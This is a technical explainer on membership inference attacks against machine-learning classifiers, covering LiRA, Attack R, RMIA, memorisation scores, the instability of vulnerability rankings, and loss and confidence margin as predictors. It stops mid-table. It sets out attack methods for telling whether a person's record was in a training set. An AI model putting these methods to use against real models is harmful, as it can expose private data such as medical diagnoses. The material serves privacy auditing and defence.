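# Predicting which training records a membership inference attack will expose: loss, confidence margin, gradient norms and SHAP values

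## Membership inference and memorisation

A membership inference attack is a procedure for judging whether a record was in a machine learning model's training set. A record is one example with its label, such as a photograph and the name of the thing in it, or a patient's measurements and diagnosis. Records in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. The attack works because a model usually behaves a little differently on members than on non-members, most often by giving the correct answer with more confidence. This difference is clear for some members but barely noticeable for many others.

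Identifying the training records most exposed to membership inference takes a lot of computing, because the strongest attacks require tens or hundreds of extra models. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that take little computing and need only the target model to predict which records are exposed. Candidates include the loss, which measures the model's error on a record; the confidence margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers; gradient norms, which measure sensitivity to small changes; and SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features.

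### What an attack reveals

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease to choose the right dose of a medicine. Someone who has one patient's clinical record feeds it to the model and studies the output. If the output reveals that the record was in the training set, they learn that the patient has the disease. This example comes from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which brought the attack to machine learning. In genetics, *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) had already shown how to tell whether a given person's DNA was in a mixture, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it.

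Shokri and colleagues' attack used only the class probabilities that a model returned. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, it reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. Its accuracy exceeded 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas. Medical models may be more vulnerable than most, because hospitals often have few patients to train on, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) links such small cohorts to high memorisation.

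A membership inference attack yields a single bit, whether or not a record was in the training data, which makes it useful as a general test of leakage. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, describe it as the easiest attack for an adversary to carry out. Developers therefore treat the risk from it as an upper bound on the risk from other attacks, assuming that a model that resists membership inference also resists reconstruction of its training data and inference of a person's hidden attributes.

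A successful attack does not necessarily harm anyone. Membership in a disease model's training set is sensitive because every member has the disease. Most training sets have no comparable shared trait, and Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* that the privacy threat is usually overstated. If the training data cover only part of a population, a target can plausibly say that the matching record belongs to somebody else, and if they cover everyone, membership reveals nothing new. This is a good argument against treating every successful attack as a breach, but a weaker one against using attacks to measure how much a model retains about individual records.

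### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Much later work uses the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) as its benchmark. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which presents the attack, frames membership inference as a choice between a world where the training set of the target model (the model under attack) included the record and a world where it did not. The attacker cannot observe either world directly and so builds samples of both.

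1. He draws many training sets from the same kind of data, arranged so that the record falls in half of them, and trains a model on each in the same way as the target. These are the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most datasets, so that 128 included any given record and 128 did not.
2. He queries every shadow model with the record and notes *p*, the probability it gives to the correct label. He then rescales it to φ(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Raw probabilities crowd up against 0 and 1, whereas the rescaled values follow a bell curve fairly well.
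3. He fits one bell curve to the values from the models with the record and another to the values from the models without it. This takes only four numbers, a mean and a variance for each curve.
4. He queries the target model, rescales its output in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.

A likelihood ratio well above 1 suggests that the record is a member. The attacker labels it a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is set so high that very few non-members would exceed it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate identifies more members than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it reduces the model to a single output and assumes that output is normally distributed.

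Shadow models let an attacker distinguish records that a single loss threshold would treat alike. Suppose the target gives the correct label of each of two invented records a probability of 0.97, which rescales to about 3.48. For the first record, the "in" curve has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the "out" curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The ratio is about 19, which is good evidence of membership. The second record is easy, so models label it confidently whether or not they trained on it. Its "in" curve is the same, but its "out" curve has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1, and the ratio is 0.87, slightly against membership.

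On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged one non-member in 1,000. A plain loss threshold identified almost none at the same rate. The two attacks differ much less in average accuracy (63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss threshold), so Carlini and colleagues urged researchers to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate instead.

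These figures also allow a check on another of Jebreel and colleagues' objections, that members are usually scarce among the people an attacker might test. If a share π of the candidates are members, the precision of the attack (the share of its accusations that are correct) is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With one member in ten candidates, 8.4% against 0.1% gives a precision of 90%, short of the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues demand. At a false positive rate of 0.001% LiRA still found 2.2% of the members, and precision rises above 99%. Scarcity alone therefore does not defeat the attack, though it restricts the attacker to a small number of very exposed records. Jebreel and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which LiRA's effectiveness collapsed under a combination of training against overfitting, thresholds taken from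 shadow models and scarce members.

### Attack R, RMIA and the price of shadow models

Studies of predictors often check their rankings against two further attacks. One is Attack R, from *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021), which needs only models trained without the record, called reference models. The attacker computes the record's loss on each reference model and sets a threshold that only a small share of those losses, say 1%, fall below. If the target model's loss on the record is below that threshold, the attacker infers that the record was in the training data.

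*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, a robust membership inference attack that adds a comparison with many random records from the population. For each record, the attacker divides the probability that the target model gives the record's label by the average probability that reference models give it. The score is the share of random records whose ratio is smaller than the tested record's by at least a set factor.

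RMIA works with far fewer models than LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 by area under the curve, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Pure guessing gives 50%. With one reference model, RMIA reached 68.6% and the version of LiRA that trains only "out" models reached 53.2%. With 254 models, half of them trained on the record, RMIA and the full LiRA both reached about 72%. Identifying single members confidently takes more models. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members with one reference model and 4.2% with 127.

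Each shadow model takes about as much computation to train as the target did. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a single LiRA run on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark, at around six days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The paper's attack needs less than 5% of the computation of the leading attacks, but it still involves training a few extra models to imitate the target. A developer who wants to compare a dozen training configurations, or whose model took weeks to train once, can seldom spare even that much computation, so there is demand for predictors that use only what the original training run has already produced.

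### The memorisation score

The usual explanation of why some records stand out is that the model has memorised them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the word an exact meaning for models that assign labels. Let *S* be the training set, *A* the training procedure, and (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) the *i*-th record with its label. The memorisation score is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ | *h* trained on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ | *h* trained on *S* without record *i*].

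The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. If models trained with the record label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 30% of the time, the score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. A typical record scores 0.01 if training on it raises the rate of correct labels from 98% to 99%. A record that models rarely label correctly even after training on it also scores 0.01 if the rate rises from 5% to 6%. A high score requires a record that is hard to predict from the rest of the data but that the model fits when trained on it.

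Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions of memorisation in *Memorization in deep learning*. They consider one of these, for language models, to amount to plain accuracy. Feldman's definition suits the study of membership because it compares training with and without the record.

It also explains why rare and odd records score high. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, some common and many rare. A set of bird photographs might hold thousands of pigeons and a single picture of an uncommon species. A model trained without one of the pigeons can still learn the label from the others, but without the single picture it has no similar example to learn from. A mislabelled record can also score high, because the rest of the data point to a different label.

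Feldman argues that a good training procedure has to fit such cases. A lone example may represent a small subpopulation that will appear again, or it may be an outlier, and one example isn't enough to tell which. In his model with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records, where the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, about 17% of the records are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a procedure that fails to fit them does about 7% worse than the best possible.

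Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained models on random subsets, each holding 70% of the data, because leaving out each of 50,000 records in turn, often enough for a usable estimate, would take millions of training runs. For every record, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. This took 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 for the smaller CIFAR-100. About 32% of ImageNet's records had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, and these were a mixture of atypical, outlying and mislabelled pictures. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy by 3.4 points, against 2.6 for an equally large random set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later experiments on language tasks as further support.

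Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, and its failure is a reason for caution about predictors that save compute. They trained the full network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. The resulting scores missed the memorised records completely. The lower layers had already learned from every record, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer no longer showed what a model trained without it would have done.

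A memorisation score is only an approximate measure of exposure to LiRA. It equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate of an attacker who infers membership whenever the model labels the record correctly. For the record in the example, these rates are about 95% and 30%, and a 30% false positive rate is too high to infer membership confidently. A record that every model labels correctly scores zero, but LiRA may still expose it if training on it raises the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.999.

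### Predictors and attacks

Both quantities nonetheless depend on the difference between a model trained with the record and one trained without it, and a developer who has trained a single model has only the first. This is the central difficulty for every predictor that takes little compute. The two invented records above received the same probability, 0.97, from the same model, but only one was exposed, so nothing computed from that probability alone can distinguish them. A predictor has to use either some other evidence from the trained model or a correlation, across many records, between how the model behaves on a record and how it would have behaved without training on it.

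A predictor has an advantage over an attack because its user knows more. An attacker does not know which records are members and must avoid labelling non-members as members. The predictor's user is a developer or auditor who holds the training set and wants to rank its records by how easily an attacker could identify them. She can also inspect the weights, the gradients and, if she saved them, intermediate checkpoints from training. A low loss gives the attacker evidence of membership, but she already knows that every record is a member, so loss is informative to her only if it correlates with the attack's success among those records.

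A developer who can rank training records by their exposure to membership inference can remove the most exposed ones, regularise the model more strongly, or use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. European law provides a further motive. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists assurance of resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the ways a developer may show that a model is anonymous. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's guide *Training and deploying AI within the GDPR framework* names membership inference among the attacks that developers of public models will need to test for.

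Validating a predictor requires shadow models, even though using it does not. Pollock and colleagues, for example, first ran LiRA in full, marked the members it identified at a low false positive rate, and counted how many of them were at the top of each predictor's ranking.

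## What it means for a record to be vulnerable

To score a predictor, an auditor needs a list of the records that really are vulnerable. Researchers disagree about how many models an attack has to succeed on before a record belongs on that list, and how confident the attack has to be.

### Three definitions

Pollock and colleagues define vulnerability on a single model. They call a member vulnerable if its score reaches the attack's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. In symbols, the vulnerable set is

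*V* = {(*x*, *y*) in the training set : *A*(*x*, *y*, θ) ≥ τ},

where *A* is the attack's score for a record, θ stands for the target model's weights and τ is the threshold. With LiRA as the attack, 2,435 of the 25,000 members of their main CIFAR-10 model were vulnerable. This definition comes closest to what an attacker could do to a released model. It leaves out how the attack would have fared if training had started from other random weights, and it puts a record that just misses the threshold in the same class as one that falls far short. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) also takes LiRA's most vulnerable records as its ground truth.

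Another definition requires the attack to succeed repeatedly. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) train the usual 256 shadow models and use each in turn as the target. A record counts as vulnerable if LiRA identifies it on at least *m* of the 128 models trained with it and never flags it as a member on the other 128. This removes some chance detections, but the choice of *m* is arbitrary. If LiRA identifies a record on three of the 128 models, the record doesn't count as vulnerable at *m* = 5, even though the model a developer releases might resemble one of those three.

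The remaining definition averages the attack's success over many models. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) train models on random halves of a dataset and define a record's attack success rate as the probability that LiRA correctly judges whether the record was in the half used for training. Random guessing gives 50%. In *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks*, Conti, Li and Picek (2025) average over attacks as well as models, and count only the models trained on the record.

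An attack's average success rate on a record does not show whether its mistakes are missed members or false positives. Suppose an attack flags one record as a member on half of the models trained on it and on none of the others. It flags a second record on every model trained on it and on half of the others. The attack's success rate is 75% on both records, but a flag on the first is certain to be right, while a flag on the second is weak evidence of membership.

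Definitions that rely on a false positive rate also depend on whether all records share one threshold or each has its own. Researchers usually pool the scores of all records and set a single threshold. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the pooled false positive rate is then the average of the records' individual rates, which may differ widely. Setting a separate threshold for each record would remove this difference but needs far more models. With 128 models trained without a record, the smallest nonzero rate that can be measured for it is about 0.8%, or one false positive.

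Jälkö and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs fewer shadow models: rescale each record's scores by the mean and standard deviation of its "out" curve. Every record then has the same false positive rate, if its scores are normally distributed. With 64 shadow models, rescaling gave an average true positive rate close to the one they had measured record by record with 4,096, whereas pooling the scores without rescaling gave too high a rate. Even a correct average can hide the worst cases. They cite an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) in which the true positive rate, at a false positive rate of 0.1% for each record, averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for the most exposed.

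### One record, one model, one outcome

Whether LiRA flags a record can depend on the random seed used in training. A developer who has trained only one model sees one outcome, which can't distinguish a record that LiRA catches in 90% of training runs from one that it catches in 10%. To estimate the rate, she would have to retrain. If the true rate is 30%, 128 retrained models give an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That estimate describes the training procedure and the data, and only indirectly the model she started with.

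However, the developer releases only one model, and an attacker will query that model. If its outputs reveal that a record was in the training data, the record is exposed even if most other models would have protected it. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that an audit applies only to the dataset and model that the auditor tested.

Which kind of vulnerability matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model needs to know which records that model exposes. One who plans to delete records or regularise more strongly will release a retrained model instead of the one she audited, so she needs to know how often similar models expose each record.

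Even for a single trained model, which records an attack exposes depends partly on chance, because the attack itself involves randomness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, held the target model fixed and built each attack six times with different random seeds. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, which is the number of records two sets share divided by the number of distinct records across both. At a false positive rate of 10%, the index for two versions of the same attack averaged less than 0.4, except for a plain loss threshold, which involves no randomness and always flags the same records. Adding shadow models made the other attacks only slightly more consistent.

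### Scoring a predictor

A predictor ranks the training records from most to least at risk. If *V* is the set of vulnerable records and *T* the predictor's top *k*, then

precision at *k* = |*T* ∩ *V*| / *k*, and recall at *k* = |*T* ∩ *V*| / |*V*|,

where the bars count the records in a set. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training records are vulnerable, and that 20 of a predictor's top 100 are among them. Its precision at 100 is 20%. Its recall is 20 out of 500, or 4%. That sounds dismal, but a list of 100 could hold at most 100 of the 500 vulnerable records, so the highest possible recall is 20%. The same ceiling applies in real studies. Pollock and colleagues often report results for the top 250 records, and with 2,435 vulnerable records even a perfect ranking would have a recall of only about 10%.

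Precision should be compared with the base rate, the share of all training records that are vulnerable, because a random ranking would have that precision on average. In the example, the base rate is 5%, so the predictor's precision of 20% is four times what chance would give. If 2,000 of the 10,000 records were vulnerable, the same precision would be no better than chance, and if only 100 were, it would be twenty times chance. Real base rates also vary. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 5.4% of the members of one of Pollock and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models and 24% of the members of their CIFAR-100 model. A precision of 20% would be almost four times the base rate for the CIFAR-10 model but below the base rate for the CIFAR-100 model.

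The length of the list also matters, because a short list is more likely to reach a high precision by chance. A random choice of 100 records from the example would contain about five vulnerable ones, and hardly ever as many as 20. In a list of ten, two vulnerable records also give a precision of 20%, but a random choice would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Some studies instead report a rank correlation, which compares the predictor's ranking of records with a ranking by attack success. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It uses the whole ranking and needs no threshold, but it gives each of the many safe records as much weight as each of the few highly exposed ones.

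Two extreme predictors show how misleading this can be. The first puts the 9,500 safe records of the example in perfect order but places all 500 vulnerable records below them. Its rank correlation is about 0.71, although its top 100 contains no vulnerable records. The second puts the 500 vulnerable records at the top in perfect order and shuffles the rest. Its precision at 100 is 100%, but its rank correlation is only about 0.14. A developer who can protect only a few hundred records would want the second predictor, despite its lower correlation.

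### Different attacks flag different records

Conti and colleagues tested whether records that are vulnerable to one attack on one model are vulnerable more generally. They took 40,000 records each from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Purchase-100 (shopping histories). They split each 40,000 at random into four parts of 10,000, to train and test a target model and a shadow model, and repeated the split 20 or 40 times. They ran 77 attacks against every target model. Sixty trained a classifier to recognise members (15 sets of features with four types of classifier), 16 compared a single number with a threshold, and one classed as a member any record the model labelled correctly.

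For each record, they calculated the share of the 77 attacks that identified it on a given model, then averaged that share over the models trained on it. They compared the 400 records with the highest averages to the 400 chosen by each of several earlier methods: a count of a record's neighbours, a general outlier detector, an estimated probability of membership, and the data Shapley value, which measures how much a record adds to the model's accuracy. The largest reported overlap was 10 records. Two random sets of 400 records from 40,000 would share four on average, so the earlier methods did little better than chance by this standard.

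The standard is open to question. The 77 attacks did not include LiRA, and 60 of them were closely related to one another, so a record's average mostly reflects whether that one family of attacks can catch it. Conti and colleagues also report that some attacks with an overall accuracy near 50% were right about certain records on every one of 8 to 12 models. But eight random guesses in a row will all be right about once in 256 tries, so guessing could produce such cases among 40,000 records.

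Wang and colleagues compared attacks more directly by running seven, including LiRA and Attack R, six times each on CIFAR-10. For any two attacks, the sets of members that each detected in at least one run generally had a Jaccard index below 0.4. When only members detected in all six runs were counted, the index was generally below 0.1. Agreement was even lower at stricter false positive rates, where a positive result is the strongest evidence of membership.

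Some of this disagreement reflects real exposure that a single attack misses. Wang and colleagues ran four attacks six times each, kept only the members that each attack caught in all six runs, and merged the four lists. The combined attack found 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1% for the best single attack. However, their LiRA used only 20 shadow models. Pollock and colleagues used 256 and found that LiRA alone caught about 93% of the records that any of three shadow-model attacks caught. LiRA with many shadow models is therefore a reasonable, if incomplete, ground truth, but a list from any single attack run with little compute will omit many exposed records.

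### Flagged records change between runs

Jebreel and colleagues ran a LiRA experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seeds. They trained 256 models per run, with measures against overfitting, and set the false positive rate at 0.001%. For each run, they listed every record that LiRA identified as a member for at least one of the 128 models trained on it. For any two runs, about half of the records on either list were on both. Across all twelve runs, 4,833 records appeared on at least one list and only 367 (7.6%) on every list. When the runs also differed in architecture, augmentation and other training choices, the overlap fell to 2.5%.

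The figure for twelve runs makes the instability look worse than it is, because a record counts only if it appears on all twelve lists. If a fixed group of records each had a two-in-three chance of being on any list, two lists would overlap by half and twelve by less than 1%. The observed 7.6% is much higher, which suggests that LiRA identifies some records almost every time and many others only occasionally.

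Requiring an attack to succeed repeatedly within a run did not make the list of vulnerable records consistent across runs. At a false positive rate of zero, the lists from two runs overlapped by 43% when Jebreel and colleagues required one success, by about 46% when they required between two and five, and by only 28% when they required 64. There were 401 records that reached 64 successes in at least one run, but none did so in all twelve. The threshold for such a low false positive rate varied widely between models, so records near it made the list in some runs and not in others.

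Rankings varied less between runs. Jebreel and colleagues also scored each record by the gap between its typical likelihood ratio on models trained with it and on models trained without it. Over the whole dataset, the rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.835. Two runs shared 330 of their top 500 records on average, but only 26 of their top 50. About 90% of the records that left the top 1% stayed within the top 6%.

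These figures suggest a realistic upper limit on a predictor's precision. If an auditor treated the top 500 records from one LiRA run as ground truth, the top 500 from another full run would have a precision of 66%. It would be unreasonable to expect a predictor that needs no shadow models to do better on the same test. A predictor may also be penalized for choosing records that barely missed the threshold on one model but would have passed it on the next.

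Averaging over models makes the list of most vulnerable records more stable, but only if there are enough models. When Conti and colleagues retrained their target models and left everything else unchanged, 236 of the 400 most vulnerable records stayed on the list for Purchase-100, but only 68 did for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MNIST. With 20 divisions of the data, each record had been in the training sets of only about five target models. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models and computed every record's success rate twice, on separate halves of them. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable records were the same. A record's average vulnerability is therefore stable for a given dataset and training procedure, although few auditors could train enough models to measure it so precisely.

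### Shadow data from a fixed pool inflate the estimates

Averaging over more models removes noise but not bias. In practice, researchers draw every shadow model's training set from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time, whereas the theory assumes a fresh sample from the whole population. The training sets therefore overlap heavily, and the models resemble one another more than they should. Jälkö and colleagues show that this makes records look more vulnerable than they are.

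Their argument starts from a standard result about sampling. If each training set contains *N* of the *N*₊ records in the pool, the variance of a statistic computed from it shrinks by a factor of about *f* = 1 − *N*/*N*₊, which is one half when each model uses half of the pool. LiRA's two bell curves become too narrow and so overlap too little. For normal curves with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, the area under the curve for one record is

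AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shrinking both variances by *f* multiplies the quantity in the outer brackets by 1/√*f*. Take an invented record whose means differ by 1 and whose standard deviations are both 1. Its true AUC is about 76%, but a half-sampled pool would make it appear to be 84%.

Jälkö and colleagues tested this on 100 records from each of two datasets, Adult (census data) and PatchCamelyon (tissue images). They kept the training set size fixed and varied the size of the pool. The larger the share of the pool that each model used, the more the average AUC exceeded a reference value from models trained on samples of the full population. Dividing the variances by *f* largely removed the error on PatchCamelyon but overcorrected on Adult when the share was large. Some of the variance comes from the randomness of training,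 which a fixed pool does not reduce. A refined correction uses models trained at two sampling shares to estimate that part separately, and it generally stayed closer to the reference on Adult.

The standard LiRA experiments on CIFAR-10 sample half of a fixed pool, so their counts of vulnerable records are probably too high. It is less clear whether this bias also changes the ranking of records by AUC. It would not if every record's variances shrank by the same factor, but the share of variance due to training randomness may be larger for some records than for others.

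### Removing vulnerable records exposes others

A record's vulnerability also depends on the other records in the training set. Carlini and colleagues showed this by removing the 5,000 most vulnerable of CIFAR-10's 50,000 records and training new models on random halves of the rest. Before the removal, LiRA identified 1.5% of all members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but only 0.1% of members among the 45,000 records that were kept. The rate after the removal should therefore have been about 0.1%, but it was 0.6%. Records that had been safe were now exposed, which Carlini and colleagues compare to peeling an onion and finding another layer.

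Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, so measurement noise was not the cause. Neither was the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random records, or the 5,000 safest, barely changed the attack's success. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicate images. To test whether removing the 5,000 outliers had freed the model's capacity to memorise other records, they replaced the outliers with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images. These should have used up the same capacity, but they did not protect the remaining records.

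The outliers had instead been masking records similar to them. Carlini and colleagues examined the ten records whose vulnerability rose most, excluding any with duplicates. They measured the attack's advantage, which rescales its success rate so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Removing all 5,000 outliers raised the average advantage on these ten records from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just 25 well-chosen records for each of the ten raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. The same procedure raised the average advantage by only 0.08 for ten records chosen at random, and from 0.02 to 0.14 for ten that had been almost perfectly safe.

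A ranking of records by vulnerability is valid only for the dataset on which it was made. A developer who deletes the top-ranked records has to retrain the model and rank the remaining ones again, and deleting one person's record at their request may expose somebody else's. Deleting in small steps does not avoid the problem. When Carlini and colleagues removed 100 records at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, the attack did almost exactly as well against the final 45,000 records as it had after a single large removal.

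## Loss and confidence margin

Loss and confidence margin take less computation than the other predictors of vulnerability. A developer can run each training record through the finished model once and compute both from the class probabilities, without inspecting the weights.

### Cross-entropy loss and the loss-threshold attack

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a record with label *y*, the loss is

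ℓ = −log *p*ᵧ,

where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss has no upper limit. Training lowers the average loss of the members, so members tend to have lower losses than non-members.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, built attacks on this difference. The simplest assumes that the loss cannot exceed some bound *B*. The attacker declares a record a non-member with probability ℓ/*B*. His advantage, meaning his true positive rate minus his false positive rate, is then exactly

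(average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / *B*.

This follows because the attacker answers "non-member" in each group with an average probability equal to the group's average loss divided by *B*, and the advantage is the difference between the two groups' probabilities.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, *B* is 1 and the advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. The attacker calls every record that the model labels correctly a member. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls this the gap attack. When half of the candidates are members, its accuracy is 1/2 plus half of the gap. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) tests this attack on a model trained on Texas hospital records, with a training accuracy of 99.95% and a test accuracy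 of 51.77%. The formula predicts an attack accuracy of 74.1%, and the measured accuracy was 74.2%.

Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so for neural networks Yeom and colleagues used a threshold instead. The attacker calls a record a member if its loss is below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. The attack needs one query per record and no extra models. When half of the candidates were members, it identified more than 99% of the members, with a precision of 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues, which needs much more computation, had reached a precision of 72–74% on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on CIFAR-100. On handwritten digits, where models hardly overfit, neither attack did much better than guessing.

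A precision of 69.4% at nearly full recall implies that the attack also flagged about 44% of the non-members. To see where such errors fall, Carlini and colleagues sorted 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members of a CIFAR-10 model's training set by loss. Members made up only 48% of the 1% of records with the lowest losses, where the attack is most confident, and none of the 1% with the highest losses. At every false positive rate below 20%, the attack did no better than chance. A high loss is therefore good evidence that a record was not in the training set, but a very low loss is almost no evidence that it was.

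### Why a low loss is ambiguous

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.05 on each of two training photographs, which means it gives each correct label a probability of 0.951. One is an ordinary photograph of a pigeon. If the developer had left it out of the training set, its loss would have been 0.06, a probability of 0.942. The other is a photograph of a rare bird, and leaving it out would have raised its loss to 2.5, a probability of 0.082. In a ten-class problem, some other label must then have a higher probability, so a model trained without the rare bird would mislabel it.

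Suppose a model has low loss on two training photographs, but only one, of a rare bird, has low loss because the model trained on it. Only that photograph is badly exposed, but a loss threshold treats both the same way.

Carlini and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real images. They trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses of four photographs, separating the models that had trained on each photograph from those that had not. Outliers had a high loss when left out of training, while inliers had a low one. Among both outliers and inliers, some photographs were easy to fit and reached a very low loss when included, while others were harder to fit and kept a higher loss.

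An attacker with shadow models can resolve the ambiguity by setting a separate threshold for each record. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, setting each threshold about halfway between the record's average losses with and without training on it raised the share of members found from almost nothing to 1.7%. LiRA also rescales the loss, fits bell curves to it and queries shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which raised the share to 8.4%. With rescaling but no separate thresholds, the share was 0.1%.

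### Whether to start from low losses or high ones

An attacker looks for low losses, but a developer needs to find the members whose losses would have been much higher without training. If unusual records keep a slightly higher loss than typical ones even after the model has fitted them, she should rank the members from the highest loss down.

Pollock and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They argue that records prone to memorisation are likely to be outliers, and that the loss on outliers falls more slowly because they are harder to learn. When training stops, a memorised outlier may still have a higher loss than an ordinary record, although both losses are low.

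The high end can mislead as well. Consider an invented training set of 10,000 records in three groups:

| Group | Records | Loss after training on the record | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unusual and memorised | 800 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Never fitted | 200 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

If the 800 memorised records are the vulnerable ones, the base rate is 8%. Ranking records from lowest to highest loss places all 9,000 typical records ahead of the first vulnerable one. Ranking from highest to lowest gives a precision of 80% at 1,000 records, ten times the base rate, but the first 200 are all records that the model never fitted. The vulnerable records have intermediate losses, so neither ranking puts them first.

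How much this matters depends on the model. The image classifiers in Carlini and colleagues' main experiments labelled every training record correctly, so few records fall in the last group. If a developer stops training early or regularises the model strongly, many records may fall in that group.

For a given record of a vulnerable type, however, a lower loss makes LiRA more likely to flag it. In the earlier LiRA example, a record with an "in" curve centred on 4 and an "out" curve centred on 0 had a likelihood ratio of about 19 when the target gave its label a probability of 0.97, a loss of 0.03. If another run of the same training procedure had produced a loss of 0.127 on that record, its rescaled output would have been 2 and the ratio only about 0.5, so LiRA would not have flagged it. Because a higher training loss can also be a sign that a record is of a vulnerable type, a ranking by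 final loss mixes two opposing effects, and which one dominates has to be determined empirically.

Leemann and others compared several properties of individual records, including final loss, gradients and the curvature of the loss, and found that final loss best predicted attack scores, according to Pollock and colleagues. That comparison measured correlation over many records. For the few most vulnerable records, Pollock and colleagues found final loss much less precise than a score built from the record's loss history.

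### The confidence margin and similar measures

Papers use the word "confidence" for several different quantities. Pollock and colleagues use it for the confidence margin, the highest class probability minus the second highest:

*m* = *p*₍₁₎ − *p*₍₂₎.

The margin is large when the model strongly prefers one answer and small when two answers are nearly tied. Computing it does not require the record's label. Three other quantities are easy to confuse with it:

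- The top-class probability, *p*₍₁₎, also ignores the label. Some early attacks called a record a member whenever this probability exceeded a threshold.
- The true-label margin is *p*ᵧ minus the highest probability among the other labels. It is negative when the model is wrong.
- LiRA's scaled confidence is log(*p*ᵧ / (1 − *p*ᵧ)), which compares the correct label with all the others together.

Three invented outputs show how they differ. Each has three classes, with the probability of the true class first.

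| Output | Loss | Top-class probability | Confidence margin | True-label margin | Scaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.357 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.357 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
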